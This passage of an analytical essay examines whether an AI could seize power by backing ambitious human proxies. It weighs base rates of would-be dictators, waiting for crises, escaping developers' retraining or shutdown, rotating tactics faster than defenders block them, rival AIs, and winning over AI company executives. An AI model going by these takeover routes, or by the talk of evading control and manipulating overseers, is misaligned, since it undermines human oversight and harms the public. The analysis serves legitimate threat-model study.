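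One success in this portfolio made up for several failures. But Lenin did not take orders from Berlin. He hoped for a revolution in Germany too, and Germany lost the war anyway. An AI would have the same difficulty directing a proxy who had just gained control of an army. According to the essay, AI surveillance will help future dictators control their subordinates, but that leaves open how the AI would control the dictator. A dictator who depended on the AI to watch everyone else might find it hard to disobey it, though he could look for another supplier.

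### Were the dictators just lucky?

Any list of successful revolutionaries leaves out the far larger number who failed. The essay considers the objection that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte happened to live in times that magnified their influence, and that nobody could reliably plan such a rise. Lenin's own expectations support the objection. In January 1917, less than two months before the tsar fell, he was in exile in Zurich and told an audience there that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution.

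The essay replies that an AI could also fail for years until an opportunity came. It adds that people can deliberately destabilise a society, as Lenin advised his followers to do, and that AI itself may cause a crisis, for example through mass unemployment. It also argues that most dictators openly wanted power and pursued it with unusual energy. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. The essay concludes that such ambition must have helped dictators, because it is much more common among them than in the general population, where it is rare.

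That inference is sound, but it doesn't show that ambitious people usually succeed. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has such ambition in a country of 100 million, which makes 10,000 ambitious people. If one dictator emerges in a generation, and there is a 50% chance that the dictator comes from this group, then ambition makes a person about 10,000 times as likely to become dictator. Yet each ambitious person still has only a 1 in 20,000 chance. An AI that backed 1,000 of them at random would have a 5% chance of having backed the future dictator.

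The AI could do better by dropping proxies who made no progress and concentrating on those who did, as the essay suggests. But once a proxy is visibly making progress, rivals and the police can see it too. Proxies in a stable country would also tend to fail together, so the 63% in the earlier calculation is too high there, though several might have a real chance at once during a crisis.

Waiting for a crisis may be harder for an AI than it was for Lenin. Developers replace their models every few months and can retrain or switch off one that misbehaves. To wait for years, an AI would have to escape their control or pass its aims on to its successors.

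### Can society adapt fast enough?

The sceptic's best defence of a bound is the efficient-market argument that the essay's author heard from a friend. It holds that able rivals have already used or closed any easy route to power, and that society pushes back against new ones. This defence doesn't depend on choosing a reference class.

However, efficient markets still reward traders who are faster or better informed, at least until others catch up. The friend's comparison therefore suggests that familiar methods won't bring easy victories, but a new method could still work for a while. The essay similarly argues that the market for power has often failed to withstand political geniuses in times of crisis.

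Societies have responded to past operations at very different speeds. Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election 12 days after the first round. Japanese police raided Aum Shinrikyo two days after its attack on the Tokyo subway, but that was about nine months after its attack in Matsumoto, for which they had at first suspected a local resident. Governments have had years to shut down the scam compounds and still haven't done so. They seem to respond fastest when the harm is obvious and they know whom to blame. If an operator worked quietly through many intermediaries, the harm might be harder to notice and to trace.

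An operator that changes its approach more often could spend less time blocked. In a simple model where defenders need 30 days to recognise and block each new approach, an operator that changes its approach every 90 days is unblocked for a third of the time, and one that changes every 10 days is never blocked.

Defenders can guard against AI outreach without recognising every attempt. A bank can delay a large transfer whatever story the customer has heard, and an employer can require two people to approve the copying of sensitive files. Some steps towards taking power also happen at human speed. Elections have fixed dates, recruits have to travel, and soldiers need time to decide whom to obey. An AI's speed would therefore help it more in conversations than in these later steps, which give defenders more time to intervene.

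There is little direct evidence on how quickly people adapt to a better persuader. Board game players have improved by studying AI that could beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether persuaders could too. After the coaching described earlier, the elite debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from -0.5 to 2.5. The researchers also estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually, and the highest estimate was 4.0 points below the AI's.

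Eight hours of coaching is much less time than whole societies have to learn. The debaters were also trying to match the AI, whereas the friend's argument depends more on whether ordinary people can learn to resist it, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test.

### Would rival AIs restore the balance?

Defenders can also use AI, and might then adapt as fast as the attacker. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines an AI with its own aims that controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control the other 99%. He cites an argument from symmetry by Jessica Taylor. If the humans split into 99 groups of equal size, and every group is as skilled as the AI at gaining influence, none of them should finish behind it. The AI would therefore hold only about 1%. "Strategy-stealing" refers to the idea that other groups could copy any strategy that worked for the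 AI.

The symmetry may not hold. The AI could lie and threaten people while its rivals obeyed the law, and it could pursue one plan while 99 groups argued about theirs. One operator might also have a better system than everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI, so that a campaign might beat a rival that has a stronger case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that even if every AI did what its owners wanted, groups seeking only growth and power might outcompete groups that also care about other things.

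Rival AIs would probably help most against an operator that needs many recruits. Many people could have an assistant that reads incoming messages and warns them about suspicious requests. Suppose such warnings stopped 90% of the 1,000 compliers in the opening example, leaving 100. In the ten-role task, if each role suits 1 complier in 100, the planner's chance of filling every role would fall from over 99.9% to about 1%. The warnings would help less against an operator that needed only one careless official to open one email.

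One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects that if AI made everyone persuasive, more people would compete for power and power would be spread more evenly. The commenter also describes the opposite possibility, in which the few owners of the most expensive machines use them to dominate everyone else. Rival AIs can check each other only if they are independent, and they might not be if a handful of companies supplied them all.

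According to the essay, an AI's first targets would be the leaders of those companies. If an AI gained influence over a company's leader, the company could give it access to software that runs almost everywhere and to conversations with nearly a billion people. Persuading one executive who already uses the AI is not mass outreach, so the record of scams and propaganda doesn't show whether it would work. But if it did work, the operator would control an assistant that many people rely on for warnings.
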